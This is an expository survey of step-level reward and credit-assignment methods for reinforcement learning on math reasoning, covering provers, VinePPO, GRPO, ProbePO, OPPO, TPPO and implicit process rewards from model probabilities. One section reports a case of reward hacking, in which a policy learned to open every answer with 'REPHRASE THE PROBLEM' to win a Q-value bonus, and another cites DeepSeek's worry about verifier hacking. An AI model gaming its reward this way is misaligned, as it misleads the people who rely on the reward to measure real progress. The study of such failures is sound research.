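The team improved coverage further by looking for the "first pit" in a wrong solution. They started from a prefix with a high estimated chance of success, took a failed solution that continued from it, and found the first step after which the estimate was zero. They added only the prefixes up to that step to the training data and generated extra completions from them. This worked better than random sampling, mainly when there were few solutions. The method resembles Luo and colleagues' search for the first error, and a weak completer can mislead it in the same way.

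### Reinforcement learning with a fixed prover

The reinforcement learning runs used the 2B and 9B models. Before training, the team fine-tuned each model on its own correct solutions. They compared outcome rewards alone with the effective reward. The bonus had a much larger weight than in search, with α = 5 for the 2B model and 3 for the 9B model. Most values of α between 0.5 and 6 gave some improvement.

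Training with the effective reward raised accuracy by 11 points for the 2B model and 15 points for the 9B model, more than 7 points above outcome-only training in both cases. The 2B model reached the final accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth as many iterations.

For every N up to 128, the 2B model trained with the effective reward also had a chance of finding a right answer within N attempts that was more than 7 points higher than that of the model trained only on outcomes. From 64 attempts on, the outcome-only model did worse than the original fine-tuned model, perhaps because its solutions had become too alike. With beam search and a budget of 16 or 32, the model trained with the effective reward also solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts.

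The sample efficiency counts only the samples used in the training run, not those used to build the verifier. Building a verifier from over 300,000 labeled prefixes, with 20 completions each, takes at least 6 million completions. If each training batch of 32 means 32 solutions, the full run of 10,000 iterations for the 2B model uses only 320,000. For a single run at this scale, building the verifier therefore takes far more sampling than it saves, even though many of the completions are shorter because they start partway through a solution. One verifier can serve several runs, though.

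The team tried the original fine-tuned 2B and 9B models as provers, and the 2B model was better for both base policies. The model in training became stronger than either prover within a few updates, but the bonus kept helping. Together with the search result for the 27B model, this is good evidence that a prover doesn't have to be stronger than the policy it helps.

The 2B result is less clear evidence that the prover has to differ from the base policy. The base policy was initialized by fine-tuning its own prover further, so the two must have been similar at first. By the earlier argument, the bonus should then have done little more than scale up the outcome-only update. The policies soon diverged, which may explain the gain. The verifier's step scores may also be less noisy than a single final outcome, which could speed up learning even without a different prover. A run with an up-to-date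 verifier of the base policy's own advantages would separate these explanations. VinePPO, published at about the same time, uses the base policy's own advantages, estimated from fresh rollouts. Setlur and colleagues expect smaller gains from VinePPO, but they base this on their theory and the hidden-sequence task.

They tested replacing the prover's advantage with its Q-value. With a strong prover, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The prover could solve the problem both before and after that line, so the Q-value was high although the line achieved nothing. In one printed example, the model then claimed that there are 104,005 ways to choose 4 people out of 25, when there are 12,650.

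The Q-value and the advantage differ only by the value of the prefix, so they would train the model identically in an idealized update that considers every possible next step. Setlur and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in real updates, which use only a few sampled steps. A step that only rephrases has an advantage of about zero under any prover, so using the advantage removes this false reward.

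The team concedes two main limits. The first is that nobody knows how to produce good provers automatically for a policy that keeps changing, although one can check whether a particular prover suits a fixed base policy if the exact values are known. They suggest training the prover and the policy together but leave this open, and they were unable to run experiments that updated the prover during training. The second is that a learned verifier makes errors, which limit how well the method can perform. Fresh rollouts from the prover would avoid these errors, but the team hasn't tested that.

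### Labels that compare a step with the one before

Later work has mostly tested the effective reward as a way of labeling steps. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) labeled 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions in two ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on each set of labels. The plain labels were soft labels from eight completions by Qwen3-8B. The other labels added a bonus based on four completions per prefix by the prover, a 1.5-billion-parameter math model.

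On PRMBench, the verifier trained with the bonus scored 49.6, compared with 38.8 for the one trained with plain soft labels. Accuracy on MATH problems was 47.2% when the bonus verifier chose among solutions and 45.4% when the soft-label verifier did. The two separated positive from negative cases about equally well, scoring 0.757 and 0.759. Using the bonus took 17% more time and required 2.4 times as many generated tokens.

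So a small prover improved the detection of bad steps but had only a slight effect on answer selection. With only four completions per prefix, the estimated advantages must have been very noisy. A method by Lee and colleagues that needs no rollouts did even better on PRMBench, at 58.8. It scores a step by how much the step raises the model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones.

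Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, compared three rules for turning success rates into positive and negative labels. They estimated each rate from 16 completions:

- The absolute rule marks a step positive if any completion succeeds, as in Math-Shepherd.
- The effective-reward rule marks it positive if the Q-value plus α times the advantage of a best-of-4 prover is above zero.
- The ratio rule marks it positive if the chance of success after the step, divided by the chance before it, exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.8 for their 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

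With 16 completions, the absolute rule labels the slip in the fraction problem positive about 48% of the time. But with exact values and the team's α of 0.8 for the larger model, the slip's effective reward is 0.04 − 0.8 × 0.48 = −0.34, so it is labeled negative. Its ratio, 0.04/0.22 = 0.18, is also well below the threshold.

Xiong and colleagues motivate the relative rules with a step that lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%. The absolute rule treats this step the same as one that raises the chance from 10% to 50%. But at the chosen settings, neither relative rule would mark the first step negative, because its effective reward is about 0.54 and its ratio is 0.92. The relative rules catch large drops but can miss small ones, even though those steps also have a negative advantage.

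The team trained two kinds of verifier on each set of labels. One was an ordinary classifier. The other, StepWiser, is a language model that reasons in writing about a step before judging it, and it is trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the label. In the search test, the base policy writes one step at a time and retries each step the verifier rejects up to five times. The table gives ProcessBench scores and the average accuracy of this search on two sets of mathematics problems.

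| Verifier and test | Absolute rule | Effective-reward rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B classifier, ProcessBench | 27.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| 1.5B StepWiser, ProcessBench | 36.1 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| 7B classifier, ProcessBench | 38.9 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B StepWiser, ProcessBench | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60.5 |
| 1.5B classifier, search | 33.4% | 33.5% | 35.2% |
| 1.5B StepWiser, search | 35.6% | 36.7% | 36.9% |
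| 7B classifier, search | 59.6% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| 7B StepWiser, search | 61.9% | 63.2% | 63.3% |

Relative labels did better than absolute labels in search, but the results on ProcessBench were mixed, although Xiong and colleagues conclude that relative labels are better for all model sizes and tests. On ProcessBench, the ratio rule did worse than the absolute rule with both classifiers, and the effective-reward rule did worse with the smaller StepWiser model. The largest gain, about 8 points, appears only with the 7B StepWiser model. The team also used the verifiers to pick the best of several correct solutions for further fine-tuning. With the 7B StepWiser model, the two relative rules scored 63.0% and 62.9%, compared with 62.5% for the absolute rule. With the classifiers, all three rules scored within 0.2 points of each other.

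The ratio rule uses no prover, and it matched or beat the effective reward in three of the four search comparisons. The best-of-4 prover doesn't add a second model either, since the team computed its success rates from the base policy's. The benefit seems to come from comparing each prefix with the previous one, and the results provide little evidence on whether another model should make that comparison.

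*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) takes its scores from a separate model and uses them as extra rewards in reinforcement learning. One experiment rewards a robot policy for visible progress on a manipulation task, and another adds a score for the reasoning to the usual rewards while training Qwen3-8B on MATH. Both the robot policy and Qwen3-8B learned in fewer steps than with outcome rewards alone. But the scores are a model's judgments, not changes in a prover's success rate. The mathematics experiment also doesn't test the bonus for individual steps, because GRPO compares whole responses.

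## VinePPO and advantages of the model being trained

If the model being trained also serves as its own prover, adding its advantages as a bonus only makes the average update larger. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) adds nothing to the outcome reward and uses these advantages only to divide the credit for a final answer among the steps that led to it. It scores steps with rollouts from the current version of the model, so there is no policy gap and no learned verifier to exploit.

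### Credit in the policy gradient

In policy-gradient training, the model writes a batch of solutions, a program checks the answers, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters so that some of the tokens it wrote become more likely and others less likely. The average update is

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Moving the parameters along ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes token aₜ more likely after prefix sₜ. The weight wₜ is the token's credit. Positive credit makes the token more likely, and negative credit makes it less likely.

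The outcome reward R, R minus a baseline and the exact advantage all give the same average update, but with different amounts of noise. Suppose the base policy in the fraction problem writes the correct expansion, and the credit is R minus 0.22, the value before the step. The credit is +0.78 when the solution succeeds (40% of the time) and −0.22 when it fails. It averages +0.18, the step's advantage, but most samples push the model away from the correct expansion. With the exact advantage, the credit is +0.18 every time. Over both possible expansions, using the exact advantage reduces the mean squared credit from 0.17 to 0.03.

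### PPO's value network and GRPO's shared credit

PPO estimates values with a second network, often called a critic, which usually starts as a copy of the language model with a single number as its output. The critic learns to predict the outcome from every prefix, like the token-level verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, except that its training data keep coming from the current policy. PPO turns the predictions into credit with a formula called generalized advantage estimation:

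$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

The reward rₜ is zero until the last token, where it equals R, and the predicted value after the end is zero. With λ = 0, a token's credit is the change in predicted value, so errors in the critic can bias the update. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving R minus the predicted value before the token. Errors in the critic then make the baseline worse but don't bias the update. However, the credit still depends on which tokens happen to be sampled later.

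GRPO, introduced with the DeepSeekMath models in 2024, has no critic. The single weight it gives to solution i, and so to each of its tokens, is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If two of eight solutions are right, every token gets an advantage of +1.73 in a right solution and −0.58 in a wrong one. A wrong solution that contains the correct expansion is penalized as much for that line as for the later mistake. Over many samples, the correct expansion is still reinforced overall because it appears more often in right solutions. If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, the group produces no update.

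Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that dropping the critic and its optimizer saves 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. They wanted to know why GRPO works so well without a critic when, according to reinforcement learning theory, accurate credit assignment should matter.

### Restarting from every step

VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with rollouts and keeps the rest of the algorithm. After the model writes a solution, it goes back to the start of each step and writes K new completions from there. A step's estimated advantage is the change in average outcome from the start of the step to its end, and every token in the step gets that same advantage. VinePPO uses K = 9 by default and never trains on the extra completions.

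The name VinePPO comes from the "vine" variant of a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm, which also restarted from intermediate states. Few environments allow this, but with text one only has to feed the prefix back into the model.

The estimated advantage is correct on average for any K. At the expansion step of the fraction problem, the mean squared credit is

$$0.032+\frac{0.311}{K}$$

The first term is the squared advantage, and the second is sampling noise from the two value estimates. With nine rollouts the total is 0.067, below the 0.17 that PPO would have with a perfect critic and λ = 1. With one rollout it is 0.34. At this step, VinePPO needs at least three rollouts per prefix to be less noisy than that version of PPO.

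Advantages estimated with nine rollouts are still visibly noisy. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction. Rewriting 2 as 14/7 gets an advantage of −0.3, and putting everything over 7 gets +0.4, although neither step is wrong or especially clever. Each advantage is the difference between two value estimates, and its standard error can reach 0.24, so both numbers may be mostly due to chance.

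### How well PPO's critic judges steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the value estimates of PPO's critic and VinePPO on steps from solutions written during training. For each prefix, they ran 256 rollouts and treated the success rate as the true value. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, PPO's critic often gave high scores to prefixes that almost never led to a correct answer and low scores to prefixes that often did. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose gradually to 65%, while VinePPO's share stayed between 70% and 90% throughout training.

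VinePPO's accuracy here depends heavily on the prefixes. If a prefix's true value is 0.5, nine rollouts can't estimate it to within 0.05, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. So a large share of the prefixes must have had values near 0 or 1, where nine rollouts nearly always agree. This fits another finding in the paper, that most steps barely change the chance of success.

In a second test, which is closer to what training requires, the team sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method scored the best one highest. PPO's critic was close to chance for most of training, while VinePPO usually identified the best step.

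The critic was well trained by the usual measure, with predictions that explained 70% to 90% of the variation in values. This is compatible with the earlier result because much of that variation may be between problems. A critic that separates easy problems from hard ones can predict values fairly well without correctly ranking two possible next steps.

The critic's errors also grew as solutions progressed, while VinePPO's shrank. The team suspects that the critic partly memorizes early steps, which resemble its training data, and fails on later steps because they vary more. Estimating value from rollouts is easier near the end, when the outcome is mostly settled.

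### Gains in accuracy and time

The experiments used DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, both first fine-tuned on MATH or GSM8K. Every method trained the models on 64 sampled solutions per problem, not counting VinePPO's extra rollouts. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods, and its lead was larger on MATH. With the 7B model on MATH, PPO reached 42.8%. *ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes 46.0% as VinePPO's original result.

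The extra rollouts make each update slower, but VinePPO needs fewer updates. The table compares training on MATH, and its last two columns show VinePPO's savings in reaching PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | Time per update, PPO | Time per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8-fold | 1.51-fold |

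The figures for the 7B model are consistent. The smaller model needs one-ninth as many updates, but each takes 4.75 times as long. That would make training only 1.9 times faster, so the average update times don't account for the reported speedup of 3.0 times.

With the smaller model, increasing the number of rollouts per prefix, K, from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy. Training also reached a given accuracy in less time, even though each update took longer. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which matters when there are few hard problems with checkable answers.

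These time savings are relative to PPO, which has to train and run a critic. GRPO has no critic, so the savings don't show that VinePPO is faster than GRPO.

### Less noise with the same average update

PPO with λ = 1, GRPO and VinePPO have roughly the same average update, apart from details such as normalization and PPO's limits on each change. VinePPO can still learn faster because each update is computed from a limited batch, and its less noisy estimates give a better update direction.

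PPO and VinePPO differ in more than their value estimates, which the paper presents as the only difference. The tuned PPO runs used λ = 1, so their advantages were the outcome minus a value, while VinePPO's are the difference between two values. VinePPO therefore also removes the randomness of later steps, which would remain in PPO's advantages at λ = 1 even with a perfect critic. Setting λ = 0 in PPO would remove it too, but training would then depend on the critic comparing neighboring prefixes, which it does badly.

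Setlur and colleagues object that adding a policy's own advantages as a bonus only rescales the average update. This objection doesn't apply to VinePPO, which uses the advantages to replace a noisier estimate of the same quantity, so leaving the average update unchanged is desirable. VinePPO also uses fresh rollouts, which keep the estimates up to date as the policy improves, while a fixed verifier's estimates can't adapt.

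The objection is stronger for problems that the model almost never solves, because its own estimated advantages are nearly all zero there, while those of a more successful prover could still differ between steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues did not compare VinePPO with training on a separate prover's advantages, so their experiments don't show which is better on moderately hard problems.

### DeepSeek's reasons for giving up step verifiers

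In January 2025, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a reasoning model trained with GRPO and mainly rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. The report lists step verifiers among the team's unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned verifier makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found step verifiers useful for reranking solutions and guiding search, but not worth their extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

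VinePPO avoids much of this because it doesn't need to judge whether a step is correct and has no verifier to retrain. A badly placed step boundary makes its credit coarser but not wrong on average. Computation remains a problem, though, and grows with the length of the solution.

### The cost of rollouts compared with GRPO

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* measures how many tokens this sampling uses. In the main experiments, the team trains Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on difficult MATH problems with numeric answers. They cut each solution at five evenly spaced points and sample k continuations from each point. They then add the change in estimated value across each segment to the GRPO credit of its tokens.

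With k = 4, each solution has 20 continuations, which are on average about half as long as the solution. The continuations therefore contain about ten times as much text as the solutions the model trains on, and make up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, GRPO makes 584 updates and the rollout method makes 50.

After the same number of updates, the rollout method with k = 4 was 1.5 points more accurate than GRPO. The table shows how this difference changes when compute is taken into account. Each entry is the difference from GRPO in percentage points.

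| Method | Same generated tokens | Same time, short run | Same time, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 | −3.3 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 | – |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| VinePPO-style variant | – | – | −1.1 |

The short run stops when the rollout method has used up its token budget. The longer run lasts as long as GRPO takes to use up its own budget, and it allows longer solutions. Comparing the methods by time favors rollouts more than comparing them by token count, because continuations are generated in large batches and never trained on. In the longer run, the result for one continuation per cut is consistent with no difference from GRPO. The VinePPO-style variant does slightly worse than GRPO, and the difference is statistically significant.

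Extra continuations brought little benefit. By the team's measure of gradient quality, all three versions were about 1.6 times as efficient as GRPO per update, so going from one continuation to four mainly added computation. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that raising K, the number of continuations, did help, but their credit consisted entirely of estimated advantages. Here the credit also includes GRPO's own, and the sampling of continuations accounts for only 4% of the mean squared update.

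Giving the step credit too much weight could also hurt accuracy. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of updates, small weights made no clear difference, but a weight of 5 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points relative to GRPO. The updates pointed in nearly the right direction throughout, so inaccurate credit doesn't explain the drop. The team suspects over-optimization, since the model moved much further from its starting point.

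These experiments show that one method's lead after the same number of updates can disappear or reverse when the other method uses the same resources to make more updates. They don't reproduce VinePPO. The VinePPO-style variant takes several clipped optimizer steps on each batch, as PPO does, but it leaves out VinePPO's nine rollouts at every reasoning step, its starting model already fine-tuned on the task, and its penalty for drifting from that initial model.

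### Rollouts at a few chosen prefixes

Hu and colleagues keep GRPO and run rollouts only where the next choice looks uncertain. Their method, ProbePO, finds the boundaries between reasoning steps and scores each boundary by the highest entropy among the next eight token choices. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. For each group of eight solutions, ProbePO selects at most five prefixes and samples eight continuations from each.

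It then pulls each estimate towards the group's average reward:

$$\hat V=\frac{8\times\text{success rate}+4\times\text{group mean}}{12}$$

Suppose two of eight solutions to the fraction problem are right, so the group mean is 0.25. One of the failed solutions contains the correct expansion but goes wrong later. If four of eight continuations from its midpoint succeed, the estimated value there is 0.50. The value rises by 0.25 in the first half of the solution and falls by 0.50 in the second.

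ProbePO divides these changes by the group's standard deviation, subtracts their average over the solution's tokens, and adds the result to GRPO's credit. Tokens in the first half get +0.29 and those in the second half get −1.44, whereas GRPO would give every token −0.58. The average credit per token is still −0.58, but the model learns to repeat the useful first half of a failed solution.

To keep that average, ProbePO subtracts an amount that depends on the whole solution, including what comes after a token, so the amount isn't a baseline. Because of this and the pull towards the group mean, ProbePO's average update can differ from that of the outcome reward, unlike that of VinePPO's basic estimator.

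The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks after equal numbers of updates.

| Model | GRPO | ProbePO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT | 17.62% | 19.34% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.49% | 48.37% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.26% | 41.11% |

ProbePO also led when each method trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 11.14 hours on the same hardware. It scored 80.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.5% for GRPO, and its six-benchmark average was 2.0 points higher.

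The comparison with VinePPO used DeepSeekMath-7B and 1,000 updates. VinePPO averaged 17.31% and took 944 GPU-hours, while ProbePO averaged 19.34% and took 231. VinePPO needed about 27,000 extra continuations per update, while ProbePO needed at most 2,560. In this reproduction, VinePPO scored 43.7% on MATH-500, higher than GRPO's 42.6%, but its six-benchmark average was slightly lower than GRPO's. VinePPO's original MATH-500 result was higher, at 46.0%, though Hu and colleagues used a stricter program to check answers.

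Choosing the prefixes seems to help. In a controlled comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, placing them at random lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 2.3 points, and leaving out the pull towards the group mean lowered it by 3.2 points. But entropy is only a rough guide, since its correlation with how much the next token affects the outcome was about 0.27.

ProbePO samples an average of at most five extra continuations per solution, the same number as the one-continuation method in the table of GRPO comparisons, but only ProbePO improved on GRPO at equal time. This may be because ProbePO samples eight continuations from each chosen prefix instead of one from every cut, but the models and training settings also differ. ProbePO's gain may also come from an undertuned GRPO baseline, since Hu and colleagues used the same learning rate for both. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, doubling the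 learning rate alone raised GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points on a smaller Qwen3 model but lowered it on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Values without extra rollouts

Two other methods from 2026 avoid extra rollouts by using Bayes' rule. Before a step, the model has some odds of success, V/(1 − V). After the step, the odds are

$$\frac{V'}{1-V'}=\frac{V}{1-V}\times\frac{P(\text{step}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{step}\mid\text{failure})}$$

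In the fraction problem, 91% of the base policy's successful solutions contain the correct expansion, compared with 38% of its failures. Multiplying the odds of success by the ratio of these rates, 2.36, raises them from 0.22/0.78 to 0.40/0.60. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds at any prefix are the starting log-odds plus a contribution from each token so far.

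Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, estimate each token's contribution by running a model over the finished solution twice, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without. They approximate the ratio in Bayes' rule by

$$\frac{\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{prefix, correct answer})}{\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{prefix})}$$

This needs one additional forward pass and no new text. The scoring model can be the one in training or a stronger, frozen teacher.

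The approximation assumes that a model given the answer writes as it would in solutions that succeed. It also uses the model's ordinary probabilities in place of those for failed solutions, which would cause errors even if the assumption held exactly. In the fraction problem, the estimated value would be 0.34 after the correct expansion and 0.05 after the slip, instead of 0.40 and 0.04. The two estimates average 0.19, below the starting value of 0.22, so the estimate tends to drift downward as the base policy writes. The summed credits should equal the outcome minus the starting value, but on 200 solutions to MATH-500 problems, the mismatch grew with solution length.

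OPPO also forces each token's credit to have the same sign as the solution's overall credit. It can penalize a good step in a failed solution less than the mistake that followed, but unlike VinePPO or ProbePO, it can't reward that step.

Li and colleagues tested OPPO on seven benchmarks and report gains of up to 6.0 points on AMC23 and 5.2 on AIME 2024 over GRPO and two other methods. In the introduction, they give 5.7 for AMC23 and attribute the largest gains to the version with a teacher. That version uses information from a stronger model as well as from final answers, so its gains don't come only from dividing the same credit better.

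*TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) uses the same additive structure in PPO's critic. An ordinary critic predicts a separate value at each prefix, whereas TPPO's critic outputs a number at each position and converts the running sum from log-odds to a probability. It learns from final outcomes with cross-entropy, so it needs neither extra rollouts nor the correct answer in the prompt. Nothing guarantees that the individual numbers match the true ratios in Bayes' rule.

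The team's results from testing PPO's critic agree with VinePPO's. They measured true values with 128 continuations at each of nine points in a solution and checked whether the critic predicted the direction of each change in value between points. The critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. After one false claim, "The only solution is x=0", the chance of success fell by 0.99 while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

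TPPO's critic was slightly more accurate than an ordinary critic with the same loss. With both trained on the same fixed policy, TPPO's critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary one. During full training, the lead grew to between 4 and 7 points.

The gains in problem solving were much larger. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight solutions per problem in training.

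| Model | GRPO | PPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |

Slightly better tracking of individual changes in value seems unlikely to explain the whole gain. The main experiments use λ = 1, so a token's credit depends on the value predicted before it and not directly on the next change in value. TPPO's value estimates were also closer to the measured ones at every position, and its training was steadier. Part of the gain came from the cross-entropy loss, since using that loss for an ordinary PPO critic also improved accuracy, though not to TPPO's level.

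Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's, but this is only limited evidence of good credit assignment. With λ = 1, the advantage is the outcome minus the prediction. If predictions stay between 0 and 1, it is always positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. Keeping predictions in that range could therefore produce much of the improvement, even if the critic couldn't tell one step from another.

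A critic avoids the need for extra rollouts but still takes time to train and run. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tried a much simpler critic, a linear regression on the model's internal activations, which increased training time by 23% to 24%. Using the critic's value as a baseline put the model 0.7 points ahead of GRPO with equal tokens, but 0.7 points behind with equal training time.

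## PRIME and step rewards read off a model's own probabilities

VinePPO gets its step rewards from extra rollouts, and PPO gets them from a critic. Step rewards can also come from the difference between the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a verifier only on whether final answers are right, then reads a score for every step from the verifier's token probabilities. This method needs no step labels and no rollouts from unfinished solutions.

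### Scoring a solution with two models

The method starts with two copies of a language model. The reference model stays fixed, and training turns the other copy into the verifier. The score of a solution y is

$$r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where the two probabilities are those of the trained model and the reference model writing y in answer to the problem, and β is a positive constant. The score is positive if training has made the solution more probable.

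Verifier training converts the score r into a predicted chance that the answer is right, 1/(1 + e^(−r)), and applies cross-entropy with the outcome as the label. This raises the probability of right solutions and lowers that of wrong ones.

A solution's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per step. In the fraction problem, suppose the reference model writes the correct expansion half the time and the trained model writes it 80% of the time. The correct expansion then contributes β log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47β to the score, while the slip contributes β log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92β. These terms are the step rewards, and their running total up to a prefix s is

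$$q(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}$$

### A value with an exponential average

Yuan and colleagues prove that this running total is a kind of value. Let the reference model finish the solution from s, and average exp(r/β) over its completions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\big]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(s)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)}=\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}$$

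The reference model's probabilities for the completions cancel, and the trained model's sum to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

$$q(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\big]$$

So q(s) is a value under the reference policy, but it uses an exponential average of outcomes instead of the ordinary average that a verifier normally learns. A step's log-ratio is the change in this value, so it is the corresponding advantage.

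The running total starts at zero for every problem, so the learned reward can match a 0-or-1 outcome only up to a constant for each problem. If it does match, then q(s) is the prefix's exponential value minus the problem's. For a prefix from which the reference model succeeds with probability p, the exponential value is

$$V_\beta=\beta\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

| Chance of success p | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
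|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 0.04 (after the slip) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.22 (before the expansion) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.40 (after the correct expansion) | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

When β is large, the value of a prefix is close to the reference model's chance of success from it, but as β shrinks toward 0, the value approaches 1 for any prefix from which the reference model can succeed. At β = 0.1, a prefix with a 1% chance of success has a value of 0.54.

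These two limits correspond to the targets of soft labels and of hard labels with unlimited completions. Yuan and colleagues argue that a score between the two limits may be more accurate than either, because soft labels underestimate the Q-value and hard labels overestimate it. But soft labels are unbiased estimates of the completer's own Q-value, and are too low only as estimates of a better solver's Q-value.

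When the reward gap between right and wrong answers is many times β, a step that changes the chance of success from p to p′ scores about β log(p′/p). In the fraction problem, the correct expansion scores +0.60β and the slip scores −1.70β. The ideal trained model would write the correct expansion 91% of the time, which is how often it appears in the reference model's successful solutions. OPPO approximates the same ratio by putting the correct answer in the prompt, and StepWiser's ratio rule compares p′/p with a threshold.

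Unlike ordinary advantages, these scores do not average to zero under the policy that defines the value. The reference model writes the two expansions equally often, so its average score at this step is −0.55β. *From r to Q* shows that this average is always −β times a KL divergence, a nonnegative measure of how far apart two distributions are, so the average is never positive.

### The preference-learning result and a version with rollouts

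*From r to Q* had already derived the token-level result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses so that the preferred one gets the higher log-ratio. If π* is the best policy for a reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, then for text

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

where s′ is the prefix after token a. The value terms cancel along a response except for the starting value, which two responses to the same prompt share. Preferences between whole responses therefore can't reveal how the original reward was divided among tokens. DPO learns one particular division, the advantage.

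Yuan and colleagues show that the result holds for any loss that uses the log-ratio as its score, not only DPO. One such loss is cross-entropy, which doesn't need preference pairs.

The exponential average can also be computed directly from rollouts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, sample 16 completions from each step, compute the average from their outcomes and train an ordinary step verifier on the results. They also show that the same value can be written as a pessimistic average over the best policy's completions. The original, optimistic form is more practical because it needs only the initial model, while the best policy is unknown.

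The table gives the accuracy of two models on MATH after fine-tuning on the solutions that the verifier scored highest.

| Labels used to train the verifier | Mistral-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further fine-tuning | 28.6% | 42.8% |
| Soft labels | 30.1% | 43.2% |
| Hard labels | 32.0% | 43.6% |
| Exponential average | 32.8% | 44.2% |

The exponential average did best, but beat hard labels by only 0.6 to 0.8 points. As with soft and hard labels, perfect verifiers for all three targets would rank prefixes in the same order, so the differences must come from noise and from how the verifiers learn.

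Sampling noise is worse when β is small. If each completion from a prefix has a 1% chance of success, all 16 completions fail 85% of the time, and the label is then 0. With β = 0.1, the average label is about 0.11, while the true exponential value is 0.54. The log-ratio method avoids this sampling error, but its scores depend on how well the trained model generalizes to completions outside its training data.

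### Better verifiers that are worse solvers

Yuan and colleagues trained their verifiers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β = 0.05, on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. They tried cross-entropy and KTO losses, which use single solutions, and DPO and NCA losses, which use pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. They then tested the verifiers on MATH-500 solutions from three models, choosing among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to a problem and scoring each solution by its lowest step reward.

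The middle column averages these nine results. Each verifier is still a language model and can write its own solutions, and the last column gives the accuracy of those solutions.

| Source of scores | Accuracy when choosing solutions | Accuracy when writing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Math-Shepherd's method | 47.8% | – |
| Log-ratio, KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
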